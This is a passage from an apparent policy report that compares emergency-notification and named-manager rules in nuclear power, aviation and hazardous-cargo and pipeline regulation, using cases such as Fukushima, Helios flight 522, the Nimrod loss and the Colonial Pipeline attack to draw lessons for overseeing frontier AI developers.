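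In the same revision, the NRC had proposed that plants report any uncontrolled release of radioactivity that led them to evacuate a building. Ten public commenters said the wording was unclear and counterproductive because it could make staff reluctant to evacuate. The NRC changed the trigger to depend on the amount of radioactivity released. The drafters of AI rules could make the same mistake by requiring a report every time a developer halts a model. It would be better to base the duty on what the model did, so that nobody hesitates to halt it.

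The NRC also stopped requiring reports that had been of little use. The old rule covered every injury that sent a worker to an outside hospital, which led to many calls about ordinary accidents. The draft narrowed this to workers contaminated with radioactivity and to events that would reach the press or other agencies. It also extended the time limit for reporting automatic shutdowns from one hour to four, but rejected the industry's view that they were "non-events".

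#### After the first call

After the first call, the plant must immediately report any worsening, any change of emergency class and the end of the emergency. It must also pass on the results of its assessments, how well its protective measures are working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". If the NRC asks, the plant must keep a line open continuously.

The best clause in the rule is the duty to report what operators do not understand. Engineers do not like to tell a regulator that they do not know why a gauge reads as it does, and most reporting forms give them no reason to. Under this rule, failing to report it is a violation. At Three Mile Island the operators had strange readings for more than two hours, and an outsider with no stake in their first explanation might have questioned it.

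The rule also covers telephone failures. If the dedicated line is down, the plant must use a commercial line or any other method that works. The plant must also report a major loss of communications within eight hours, so the NRC should learn that a plant is hard to reach before it needs to contact the plant. An AI developer registered in New York does not have to tell anyone when its phone lines fail.

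### The office that takes the call

The NRC's operations centre in Maryland, outside Washington, operates around the clock. A headquarters operations officer there answers calls on direct telephone lines from each plant's control room and technical support centre, and from the emergency facility where the company manages the wider response.

The NRC's manual requires this officer to assess independently, at the time of the call, whether the reactor is safe and likely to stay that way. The officer asks how significant the event is, what condition the plant is in now and what could happen next. An optional NRC worksheet lists the questions in their usual order so that the caller can prepare answers. The manual also advises against local jargon, because the officer takes calls from every plant and may not recognize one plant's abbreviation for a pump.

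A regional duty officer and an emergency officer can then bring in specialists and senior managers. The NRC trains the person who answers the phone to assess the report and find whoever should hear about it.

For an alert or anything more serious, the plant also automatically sends data on the core and its cooling system, conditions inside the containment building, how fast radioactivity is escaping, and the weather at the site, which determines where a release would drift. Officials can follow these readings without interrupting the people in the control room. The readings still need explanation, so the data feed supplements the open line.

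The NRC uses all this mainly to check on the company. It monitors whether the plant recommends the right protective measures to the state, offers technical help and keeps other federal agencies informed. The company still runs the reactor. A government would be in much the same position with an AI developer, because it could question the people operating the system but could rarely replace them.

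Responsibility is fairly easy to trace afterwards. The NRC records every conversation with the centre, and companies send detailed written reports on many events, including their root causes, within 60 days. The NRC's *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025) has an entry for almost every working day, so the public can see what plants have reported. But the agency kept the recordings for only a month, according to the 2013 manual. That is long enough for a reactor accident, which is noticed quickly, but in the Medicare case the recordings would have been gone before OpenAI knew there was a problem.

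### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC last amended section 50.72 in March 2023, according to the text in force in July 2026. It has since written a parallel rule for plants that choose Part 53, its new licensing system for advanced reactors. The NRC published Part 53 on 30 March 2026 in *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), and it took effect on 29 April, according to the NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* (2026).

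Most of the new rule matches the old one, including the one-hour limit, the open line and the duty to report what staff do not understand. The main difference concerns four- and eight-hour reports. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* allows a company to send these by methods other than the dedicated telephone, such as e-mail, if it meets the deadline and confirms that the NRC has received the report. A duty to confirm receipt would have been a simple remedy for OpenAI's unread message to Services Australia.

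Larger changes may follow. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to abolish all telephone reports of non-emergency events (*NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements*, Nuclear News, 2021). The agency's staff then worked on a narrower plan to remove six of the reporting requirements and keep those important to safety. The NRC estimated that this would save about $4.0 million in operating costs for the industry and $5.1 million for the agency, before discounting, over the whole period it studied. The industry's saving is small when spread across all the country's plants, which suggests that an hours-long reporting deadline is cheap to meet once a company already has people on shift.

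A broader proposal in September 2026 would also update the non-emergency requirements (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026), with comments open until 9 November (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). Power Magazine describes another proposal from the same summer that touches on emergency preparedness. Both are part of a review of the NRC's rules that President Trump ordered. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations and 27 rulemakings in the review and, in a letter to the NRC's chairman, questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect of the changes.

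Removing reports that nobody acts on is reasonable, and the NRC did it in 1983. Removing too many carries some risk, because calls about lesser events give shift managers and operations officers regular practice in talking to each other before a disaster.

### How well the calls work

The NRC measures how well plant staff choose an emergency class, notify the authorities and recommend protective measures in drills and exercises. Its indicator is the percentage of these tasks that they completed both accurately and on time over the previous two years. A plant that falls below 90% gets closer attention from the NRC, and one that falls below 70% gets more still. Plants have generally stayed well above 90%. A second indicator tracks whether the people in key emergency roles have taken part in a recent drill.

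This evidence is better than any that exists for the medicines industry's 24-hour contacts. It shows that ordinary shifts can classify a complicated event and start telephoning within half an hour when they have thresholds, forms and practice. The scores probably overstate the plants' performance somewhat, because companies collect the data themselves and people in a drill know that an emergency is coming, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island spent the first hours unaware that they were in one. When the NRC revised its emergency rules in 2011, it tried to reduce this effect by seeking challenging exercise scenarios that would not teach participants what to expect.

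The drill scores do not measure how much the calls reduce harm. Serious accidents at US plants have been very rare since 1979, and the telephone rules came at the same time as better operator training, improved control rooms and inspectors stationed at the plants. The NRC points out that emergency preparedness cannot make the initial failure less likely, so it can only improve what happens afterward.

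Countries have a similar arrangement among themselves. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Each member must name a point of contact that is continuously available, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps one of its own. The IAEA tests these contact points by sending them messages and checking who acknowledges them. These tests cost almost nothing and find disconnected numbers and unread inboxes. But an acknowledgement proves only that someone saw the message. The IAEA would have to ask for a decision to measure how long it takes to reach someone who can make one.

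### Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 strained a named-officer system far more than any drill. Separate inquiries for Japan's parliament and its government reconstructed the communications in reports published in 2012.

When the earthquake struck on the afternoon of 11 March, the top two executives of TEPCO, the plant's owner, were both away from Tokyo. The president, Masataka Shimizu, was in Nara in western Japan, and the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, was in China. Shimizu got as far as Nagoya and boarded a military aircraft late that night, but it turned back after take-off because the defence minister wanted aircraft kept for disaster relief. Shimizu reached head office the next morning, and Katsumata arrived later that day.

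The first warnings went out on time without them. After a fatal accident at a fuel plant in 1999, Japan had required nuclear operators to appoint an emergency preparedness manager at each site, with a legal duty to notify the authorities. At Fukushima Daiichi this was the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida. The plant reported the loss of AC power at 3.42 p.m., minutes after the tsunami flooded its generators, and sent a more serious notice at 4.45 that emergency cooling might have failed. If the duty had been Shimizu's instead, notification might have been delayed while he looked for a train.

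The government was slower, declaring a nuclear emergency at 7.03 p.m., more than two hours after the more serious notice. The industry minister went to the prime minister, Naoto Kan, for approval, but Kan had questions about the situation and the law, and then left for a meeting with other party leaders. A US shift manager has 15 minutes to make the equivalent decision and does not need a politician's approval.

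#### How the messages travelled

News from the plant was supposed to go through TEPCO's head office and the nuclear regulator to the prime minister's office. A local emergency centre about five kilometres from the plant was meant to coordinate the response. The earthquake cut the centre's power and most of its communications, and the building had no filters to keep out radioactive dust. Its staff abandoned it within days.

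Kan and his ministers gathered on the fifth floor of his office building, away from the crisis centre in the basement. The regulator told them little, so they relied on a few TEPCO representatives who had come to advise them. These advisers had to telephone head office for information and often knew hardly more than the ministers. When a hydrogen explosion blew apart the building around the first reactor on the afternoon of 12 March, people in the prime minister's office learned of it from television.

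Kan had flown to the plant that morning to question Yoshida in person, and his office later telephoned the site directly. The parliamentary inquiry criticised these interventions for disrupting the chain of command and taking up time that the plant's managers needed. The criticism is fair, but Kan's actions are understandable, because he was getting almost no information through the official route and had to decide how many thousands of people should leave their homes.

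#### The order Yoshida ignored

On the evening of 12 March, Yoshida's crew began pumping seawater into the first reactor. Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO adviser at the prime minister's office, phoned and told him to stop because the government was still discussing the matter. Head office agreed with Takekuro. Yoshida quietly told a colleague to keep pumping no matter what he said next. He then gave a loud order to stop, which head office heard over the video link, but the pumping continued.

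Yoshida was almost certainly right to keep pumping water. He was in charge of the site, he understood the danger best, and the reactor badly needed cooling. But a nervous adviser in Tokyo could countermand him, and the pumps kept running only because he was willing to deceive his superiors. The deception left head office and the government with a false picture of the reactor, which could have led to bad decisions elsewhere.

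The US rule that the emergency director can act unilaterally is meant to prevent this, although no US director has faced calls from a president's staff while three reactors were overheating. For a frontier developer, the comparable case is a duty officer who wants to halt a model while someone in the chief executive's office asks for more time. The company needs to decide in advance that the halt stands until a named person formally takes over the decision.

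#### The joint headquarters

Communication broke down most seriously in the early hours of 15 March. Shimizu had telephoned ministers about withdrawing people from the plant, and they understood him to mean everyone. TEPCO maintained that it had always intended to leave a core team. The parliamentary inquiry found no evidence that the company had planned to abandon the site, and blamed both Shimizu's vague wording and the government's distrust. Kan still defends his reading of the calls.

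Kan summoned Shimizu before dawn, then went to TEPCO's head office at about half past five and set up a joint headquarters there. The industry minister and one of Kan's advisers stayed in the building. They could now watch the same video link to the plant as TEPCO's managers and ask the people in the room questions. Information flowed much better as a result.

Officials who work in the company's offices may start giving orders on technical matters or become too close to the managers to judge the company impartially. The benefit of the move was shared information. A minister who can see what the operators see has less reason to call the control room, and a rule against such calls would do little to stop a prime minister who has heard nothing for hours. TEPCO's video link had been working since the first evening, but no one in the government arranged to join it for more than three days.

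## Aviation: accountable managers and postholders

European and American airlines must name the managers responsible for safe operations, and regulators check those managers' qualifications. The rules that create these posts do not require anyone to be reachable around the clock. Aviation has other staff who can be reached at any hour, including flight dispatchers and security coordinators, but their posts fall under separate rules.

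### The manager who controls the money

European airlines operate under Regulation 965/2012, whose text Britain kept when it left the EU. Under *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*, in the version published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, an airline must appoint an accountable manager with authority to ensure that the company can finance and carry out everything the rules require. The accountable manager must also set up and maintain an effective management system.

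An airline's accountable manager has authority over the budget and so, unlike a drug company's QPPV, cannot blame a staff shortage on someone else's control of the money. The chief executive often holds the post. If someone else does, inspectors must confirm that this person has direct access to the chief executive and enough funding, according to the North Macedonian CAA's *Checklist Nominated persons qualification review* (2026), which follows the European rules.

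Postholders are managers who report to the accountable manager, and the airline nominates each of them to the regulator as responsible for one area. UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.135 Personnel requirements* lists four areas: flight operations, crew training, ground operations and continuing airworthiness, which means keeping the aircraft fit to fly.

For the first three posts, candidates should have five years of relevant work experience, at least two of them in aviation. The head of flight operations should hold or have held a pilot's licence, and if it has lapsed, the deputy needs a valid one. The head of crew training should be a current instructor on a type of aircraft that the airline flies. The North Macedonian checklist also has inspectors look at how the posts fit together:

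- The operations manual describes each postholder's responsibilities and gives the person's name.
- One person may hold several posts, or combine one with being accountable manager, if this suits the size and complexity of the airline and the person is competent in every role.
- A postholder at one airline, unlike a QPPV, should not hold a post at another unless the regulators concerned agree.
- Postholders' contracts give them enough hours for management. Many are working pilots, so this is easy to neglect.
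- Someone continues to supervise each area when its postholder is away.
- The manager who monitors compliance reports directly to the accountable manager and is not a postholder, so nobody checks their own department.

Much of this detail comes from non-binding standards and guidance. An airline that follows the standards counts as complying with the regulation, but it can also show compliance in another way.

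The regulator checks the first nominations before it issues the airline's operating certificate. After that, the airline can replace a postholder without asking permission. *Executive Director Decision 2017/007/R* (2017), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), clarified that the airline only has to inform the regulator at least 20 days before the change. If the change is unforeseen, for example because a postholder falls seriously ill, the airline should give notice "at the earliest opportunity", according to the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder*.

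A change of accountable manager needs prior approval, according to EASA's *FAQ n.19140*. So does a change of key staff at the separate organisations that manage aircraft maintenance, under UK CAA's *CAMO.A.130 Changes to the organisation*. Airlines can still fill some other posts quickly, while the regulator keeps a veto over who controls the budget. This seems reasonable, since a weak head of ground operations has a superior who can step in and a weak accountable manager may not.

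### Five American posts and an accountable executive

US rules require large airlines to fill five full-time posts or their equivalents: director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve a different set of posts if the airline shows that it can operate just as safely (eCFR, *§ 119.65 Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121*).

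Some US experience requirements are stricter than Europe's. According to an Allied Pilots Association summary for its members, a director of operations must hold the highest grade of pilot's certificate and have at least three years' recent experience managing flights by large aircraft. The FAA checks candidates' experience against their résumés and references.

An airline must list the five managers' names and business addresses in its manual and notify the FAA within 10 days of any change or vacancy. The FAA can therefore learn of a departure after the manager has left, whereas European regulators normally hear of a planned change in advance. Officials can send formal letters to a business address, but they can't use it to reach someone urgently at night.

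The regulation does not limit how long a post may stay empty. In a temporary 2012 notice to its inspectors, *Management Vacancies Under Sections 119.65 and 119.69*, the FAA said that a vacancy should last only as long as the airline reasonably needed to fill it, and that 10 to 60 days was current practice. Two months is a long time for an airline to have no director of maintenance. Section 119.65 does not require a named alternate, though a sensible airline would have one.

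Newer rules add an accountable executive above these managers. *Part 5 Safety Management Systems* (eCFR, 2025) requires each airline to identify an executive who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and staff they need, and retains ultimate responsibility for their safety. The airline must also specify which levels of management can accept a safety risk, which makes it easier to establish later whether the person who accepted one had the authority to do so.

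The accountable executive signs the safety policy and approves the emergency response plan. The plan must cover the delegation of emergency authority, so the executive decides in advance who can act while the executive is asleep or on a flight. The plan therefore links the accountable officer to the duty officer, and different people can hold the two roles.

### Who answers at night

When an aircraft is in trouble, the airline's operations control centre is probably a better contact for officials than its accountable manager. Staff at the centre follow the airline's flights and can reach crews by radio or text message. In the United States, a licensed dispatcher shares responsibility with the captain for planning a scheduled airline flight, monitors its progress, and must cancel or replan it if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely.

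United Airlines' dispatcher Ed Ballinger showed the value of this authority on 11 September 2001. At 9.19 a.m., after two hijacked aircraft had hit the World Trade Center, he began warning flights to beware of cockpit intruders, without waiting for instructions from the company or the government. But he was responsible for 16 transcontinental flights, too many to warn quickly, and had to contact them in turn. The warning reached United 93 about four minutes before hijackers attacked its crew.

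The government's official route for getting military help was slow that morning. It ran through the FAA's hijack coordinator, who was visiting an airport in Puerto Rico. Air traffic controllers in Boston instead called the air defence sector directly, nine minutes before the first aircraft struck. The military had less warning of the other hijackings that day.

#### Security coordinators

Under eCFR's *Part 1542*, an airport must designate one or more security coordinators as its "primary and immediate contact" on security with the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency responsible for aviation security. The airport must ensure that at least one coordinator is available to the TSA "on a 24-hour basis". It puts the coordinator's name and means of contact in a security programme that the TSA approves.

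The eCFR text requires aircraft operators to appoint a security coordinator at corporate level and to have that person or an alternate available 24 hours a day. Because this duty is set by regulation, it has a stronger legal basis than the QPPV's night duty, which rests on guidance. Neither TSA rule sets a time limit for answering a call.

Besides taking messages, airport coordinators must complete training, review the airport's security functions and immediately start correcting any breach of the rules. They may have other duties, so a small airport does not need to pay several people just to answer the telephone.

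The TSA has its own reason to want an airport contact who will answer. In an emergency, it can amend an airport's security programme with effect from the day the airport receives the notice, and an appeal does not suspend the change. Airports must in turn notify the TSA of certain changes, including changes to their security staffing, within six hours of discovering them, and describe their interim measures.

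#### Reporting deadlines

When an aircraft crashes, a US operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, immediately and by the fastest means available. The board staffs a response centre around the clock. European law requires anyone involved who knows of an accident or serious incident to notify the investigators without delay. Greece's investigation board, the AAIASB, gives a mobile number marked "24/7" at the top of *ACCIDENT of 5B-DBY Airplane on 14/08/2005* (2006).

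Less serious events can be reported later. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, pilots, engineers, controllers and certain other staff must report a reportable event within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, usually to their employer. The employer must then inform the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. These reports are meant for learning, not for responding to an event still in progress, for which the combined six days would be far too slow. Anything urgent should already have been reported by telephone.

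| Role | Main job | Must someone be reachable at all hours? |
|---|---|---|
| European accountable manager | Pays for and ensures compliance | No |
| European postholder | Manages one area of safety | No |
| US management posts | Run operations, maintenance and safety | No |
| US accountable executive | Has final authority over operations, money and staff | No |
| US airport security coordinator | Deals with the TSA on security | Yes |
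| US airline security coordinator or alternate | Deals with the TSA on security | Yes |

### Helios Airways flight 522

On 14 August 2005 a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios Airways took off from Larnaca for Prague via Athens. An engineer had set the cabin pressurisation to manual for a test that morning and not set it back to automatic. The pilots missed the setting in three separate checks. They lost consciousness from lack of oxygen as the aircraft climbed, and the aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens. All 121 people on board died.

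The airline's contact point worked, and within about two minutes of the first alarm the captain was talking to the Helios operations centre, which put a ground engineer on the radio. The engineer, who had carried out the test, asked the right question, whether the pressurisation panel was set to automatic. But the captain, probably already short of oxygen, asked instead where to find some circuit breakers.

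#### The posts on paper

Helios had an accountable manager, who was also its chief executive, and all four postholders. Its manual described their duties in detail, but the investigation found that the structure worked much less well than the manual suggested.

The training manager had resigned in June 2004. Fourteen months later, at the time of the accident, the head of flight operations was still covering both jobs. The airline had chosen a replacement, who was injured and could not take the post. Inspectors had kept warning that filling the vacancy was urgent. They also found in repeated audits that the managers who worked as pilots spent too little time in the office.

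The accountable manager told investigators that nobody had ever informed him of a problem that might be reducing safety. The British regulator, whose inspectors audited Cypriot airlines under contract, said he had received warnings in November 2003 and in March and July 2004 that the airline fell short of expected standards and lacked operational management control.

A chief operating officer who had joined Helios two weeks before the crash wrote afterwards that the company had no formal budgets and that its accountable managers did not make the decisions about resources. If his account is right, Helios had given people the titles and responsibilities without the control over money that European rules were supposed to guarantee. He also described "a culture of fear", although the chief executive had an open-door policy that offered staff 15-minute meetings, for up to two hours a week in total.

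#### Auditors without powers

In July 2004 a British inspector wrote that the lack of management control was now unacceptable and that there was evidence of "flight safety being compromised". He marked every finding as urgent, with deadlines such as seven days or before the next flight. According to a handwritten note on the report, an audit cleared all the findings in March 2005, eight months later.

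This was partly because the British inspectors could advise but not give orders. Cyprus's Department of Civil Aviation had the power to act, but an international audit in 1999 had found that it lacked the expertise to assess the inspections done on its behalf. In November 2004 the department told Helios that several maintenance findings were serious enough to require suspending the airline's certificate. It then temporarily moved the findings to a lower class to give Helios time to correct the problems. The investigators objected to this practice because the top class is meant to stop an airline from operating before it has an accident.

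FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report* lists the deeper causes the investigators identified. They included the airline's deficient organisation, quality management and safety culture, and the regulator's long-standing failure to carry out its oversight duties properly. The investigators also cited poor teamwork in the cockpit and the manufacturer's ineffective response to earlier pressurisation incidents.

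Regulators can also overestimate what they learn from dealing with named managers. An Australian parliamentary inquiry quotes a report on the regulator's surveillance of Pel-Air, whose air ambulance ditched in the sea in 2009. According to the report, the regulator was so familiar with the company and its key people that it felt it knew the actual operations in detail, which "clearly was not the case".

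#### Two courts, two answers

Cypriot prosecutors charged Helios and four of its officials with manslaughter in December 2008. Three years later the court acquitted them, ruling that the prosecution had not shown a causal link between the defendants' alleged negligence and the crash. The Supreme Court set the acquittal aside in December 2012 and ordered a new trial. The attorney general then dropped the case because Greek courts had already heard the charges.

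A Greek court convicted four Helios officials of manslaughter in April 2012 and sentenced each to ten years in prison. One won his appeal the following year. The others lost theirs, but the court let them pay about €79,000 each instead of serving their sentences.

The Cypriot acquittal suggests how hard it is to hold managers criminally responsible. It is fairly easy to show that an airline left a training post vacant, but much harder to prove that a permanent training manager would have led these two pilots to notice the switch. A regulator can act on the vacancy without proving that it will cause a crash, so the inspectors' findings in 2004 offered a better chance to hold managers to their duties than a trial seven years after the crash.

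### The Nimrod and the duty holders

British military aviation went further than the airlines in making named people personally responsible. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, published the independent Nimrod Review in October 2009. It concentrated on the aircraft's safety case, a document meant to identify everything that could go wrong and show that the risks were under control. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the safety case not long before the accident. The document missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft and left open more than 40% of the hazards it did identify. Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had assumed the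 Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. He also criticised years of reorganisation and cost-cutting that had distracted the Ministry of Defence from safety.

The ministry created a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010. It also introduced a chain of named duty holders, who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying under their command. Despite the similar name, a duty holder is an accountable officer and not a duty officer on shift. The chain has three levels:

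- A senior duty holder, normally the head of the service.
- An operating duty holder, typically a senior commander responsible for a group of aircraft fleets.
- A delivery duty holder, typically the commander of an air station.

Duty holders must keep risks tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who cannot do this must refer the risk upwards or stop routine flying. This gives a station commander a formal way to refuse a risk, and it leaves a record of who accepted it. But an airline's accountable manager has more direct control over the causes of many risks, because a station commander does not buy the aircraft or set the defence budget.

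Under this system, the armed forces have been willing to ground aircraft. In April 2014 the RAF paused all flying in its air cadets' gliders because it could not be confident that they were airworthy. Much of the fleet stayed grounded for well over a year, and many teenagers missed the chance to fly. The decision was probably right, but grounding cadet gliders is much easier than grounding a reconnaissance aircraft that troops in combat depend on, as they did on the Nimrod.

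Accident figures alone cannot show how well duty holders work. The ministry introduced duty holders at the same time as the new regulator and other changes, while the forces were retiring old aircraft, including the Nimrod, and then withdrawing from combat in Afghanistan.

### Blame and protected reporting

Haddon-Cave publicly named ten people he held responsible, at the ministry, BAE Systems and the contractor QinetiQ. He also recommended a just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment but still answer for reckless behaviour. Public blame can conflict with that aim, because an engineer who has seen colleagues named in a national inquiry may hesitate to report a mistake.

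The aviation industry learned the value of such reports from a crash near Washington in December 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

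The FAA started a confidential reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involves an accident or a crime.

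EU Regulation 376/2014 applies the same principle. Employers may not punish staff for events they report, and authorities generally may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only from a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law also still applies, so a prosecutor can pursue a case even where the airline or aviation regulator would take no action.

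Some of the best evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reports comes from Denmark. In 2001 a new law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from penalties when they reported incidents. The number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, so controllers had evidently been leaving many incidents unreported. Protection may not explain the whole increase, because the law also made it an offence not to report. More reports also do not prove that flying became safer.

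These protections mainly serve the people who make or notice mistakes in daily work. An accountable manager who receives three warnings and does not fix the problems is in a different position, and penalising that manager need not deter pilots from filing reports. It could even encourage reporting, because a written report would put the manager on notice. But managers might then prefer not to hear bad news. Helios invited its crews to submit safety reports, yet its chief pilot recalled hearing complaints about the captain of flight 522 without ever seeing a written one. Its chief executive said that no safety problems had reached him. An accountable manager should therefore answer for whether warnings get through, as well as for how they are handled.

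### Evidence on whether the posts improve safety

As with the QPPV, researchers have no comparison group, because every large airline under the same regulator has to fill these posts.

*Organising for Flight Safety* (Dannatt, Marshall and Wood, 2006) audited how eleven major airlines organised their flight operations divisions. Eleven airlines have too few accidents to show which arrangement is safest. A 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau covered safety management systems more broadly, of which an accountable executive is one part. It found few rigorous studies and no agreement on which parts of these systems improved safety most.

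Airlines must report every vacancy in the five management posts to the FAA, so researchers could use information the agency already receives to test whether inspection findings or minor incidents increase while a post is empty. They would have to allow for managers leaving because an airline is already in trouble. It would help to compare vacancies caused by resignation with those caused by illness or death, which are less likely to result from the airline's problems.

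## Pipelines and hazardous cargo: a number that must be answered

US rules on hazardous cargo and pipelines explicitly require companies to have someone who can be reached. A company that ships dangerous chemicals must print an emergency telephone number on the paperwork, and whoever answers must know the cargo or have immediate access to someone who does. Operators of critical pipelines must give the government the names of a cybersecurity coordinator and an alternate, one of whom must be available at any hour.

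### What counts as an answer

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets the cargo rule in section 172.604 of the federal hazardous materials regulations. According to eCFR's *Emergency response telephone number*, someone must monitor the emergency number while the material is in transit, including during storage along the way. CHEMTREC (2025), a call centre that shippers can hire, describes this as a 24/7 duty, but a company that ships once a month could lawfully leave the line unstaffed between shipments.

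The person who answers must know the material and have comprehensive information on handling an accident, or have immediate access to someone who does. PHMSA said in the Federal Register (2009) that callers must get this information promptly. It also agreed with the International Association of Fire Chiefs that the contact must do more than read aloud from a general reference book, which the fire crew may well have too.

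A telephone number that requires a call back, such as one for an answering service, answering machine or beeper, does not satisfy the rule. On the morning of the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear regulator's regional office relied on an answering service and beepers, neither of which would have met this requirement. Firefighters beside a leaking tank may have only minutes to decide whether to use water or move people away. The rule sets no time limit in minutes, but the ban on call-backs has much the same effect.

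The rule also requires a foreign number to include its country code, so that a firefighter can dial it without looking anything up. The number must follow the description of the cargo or stand out on the page, for example in larger type or another colour. PHMSA had received complaints about numbers in small print that blended into the surrounding text. Small quantities are exempt, as are some listed goods such as dry ice, castor beans and electric wheelchairs.

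### Shared call centres

A small shipper would struggle to keep a chemist on duty all night, so the rule lets shippers print the number of an outside service that can provide the information and accepts responsibility for doing so. CHEMTREC, which the US chemical industry founded in 1971, is the best known. The shipper must give the service current information about the material before the cargo leaves.

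The service also has to work out whose cargo the caller is looking at, and for years the shipping papers did not have to name the service's customer. A truck might take drums of solvent to a freight forwarder, which wrote new papers under its own name but kept the original shipper's emergency number, and a railway might then copy those papers. If the drums leaked, the service could not match them to a customer and could give only general advice. This was most dangerous for cargo with a vague label such as "flammable liquid, not otherwise specified", because the right response can depend on the ingredients.

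In 2009 PHMSA required the papers to identify the company registered with the service, by name or contract number. UPS estimated that the change would take 40 to 60 weeks and cost it $1 million to $1.5 million. UPS and FedEx asked for two years to comply, but PHMSA allowed about one, replying that many companies already included this information. Even if UPS was right about the cost, that seems a reasonable price for making an emergency number useful.

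Some commenters argued that only the shipper fully understands its product. PHMSA agreed that the shipper knows the product best, but continued to allow shared services and reminded shippers to give them complete information. At 3 a.m., a well-briefed service is probably better than a shipper whose only expert may be asleep.

Errors can still spread from one set of papers to the next because carriers may rely on the number they receive unless they know, or reasonably should know, that it is wrong.

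### When inspectors dial the number

Inspectors test the numbers by calling them. On 8 October 2024, a PHMSA investigator visited ITD Chemical in Tucker, Georgia, and examined the papers for 208 pounds of corrosive liquids bound for Alabama. According to PHMSA's *Notice of Probable Violation* (2025), the investigator called the emergency number in front of a company representative and found that the number, which the shipper had mistyped, belonged to an adult entertainment company.

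ITD Chemical sent proof of the correction within a week. PHMSA proposed a combined penalty of $4,950 for the wrong number and an unsigned certificate, after a 25% reduction for corrective action. The legal maximum was $89,678 for each violation, or $209,249 if the violation led to death, serious injury or substantial destruction of property. A small fine is fair for a typing error, but a fire crew calling the wrong number would have been no better off than if the shipper had deliberately left the number out.

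Other penalties have also been small:

- PHMSA fined a Seattle shipper $1,040 in 2009 for leaving the number off the papers for fire extinguishers and a corrosive chemical.
- A Texas oilfield company paid $3,530 for listing a number it had no authority to use and for failing to train its staff, as PHMSA's *2019 Annual Civil Penalty Report* (2020) records.
- A Memphis chemical company paid $3,840 for missing shipping papers, including the emergency number, and missing training records, according to PHMSA's *2021 Annual Civil Penalty Report* (2023).

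For rail shipments, the Federal Railroad Administration (2022) suggests a penalty of $4,000 for omitting the number.

PHMSA does not appear to publish how often calls to these numbers fail to reach the right person. Its penalty lists include the companies that inspectors caught, but not the calls that succeeded.

### The Colonial Pipeline attack

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, later told senators that a control-centre supervisor ordered a shutdown and that staff had stopped the entire pipeline by 6.10. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the shutdown lasted a week and affected 5,500 miles of pipeline supplying fuel to the East Coast.

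Colonial had a duty officer with the power to act, and its first hour went fairly well, but its contact with the government went less well. The company called the FBI that morning but not the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies defend their networks. The FBI brought CISA in. Four days after the attack, CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators that his agency was still waiting for technical details it could use to protect other companies.

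Until then, TSA, which oversees pipeline as well as aviation security, had only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines and did not track which operators followed them. It issued its first mandatory directive on 27 May, less than three weeks after the attack.

### The coordinator's duties

TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) gave operators of critical pipelines seven days to supply the names, titles, telephone numbers and email addresses of a cybersecurity coordinator and at least one alternate. Operators also had seven days to report any later change. The coordinator had to:

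- be a US citizen eligible for a security clearance;
- serve as the main contact with TSA and CISA on cybersecurity, including intelligence about threats;
- be accessible to both agencies 24 hours a day, seven days a week;
- coordinate security practices within the company;
- work with law enforcement and emergency services.

The clearance provision is meant for cases where officials need to share classified intelligence. But a coordinator who is only eligible for a clearance may not hold one yet, so an official might be unable to explain a classified warning over the phone.

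The original directive required the coordinator to be accessible at all hours, which no one person can manage for long. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* (2024) requires either the coordinator or an alternate to be accessible, and it applies the citizenship and clearance conditions to alternates too. Extending those conditions is a useful correction because an alternate who answers at night can do little if officials cannot trust them with the information.

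Neither version requires technical knowledge or sets a time limit for answering a call. The coordinator must work "at the corporate level" but does not need the power to stop a pipeline. Airport security coordinators, by contrast, must complete training.

### From 12 hours to 24

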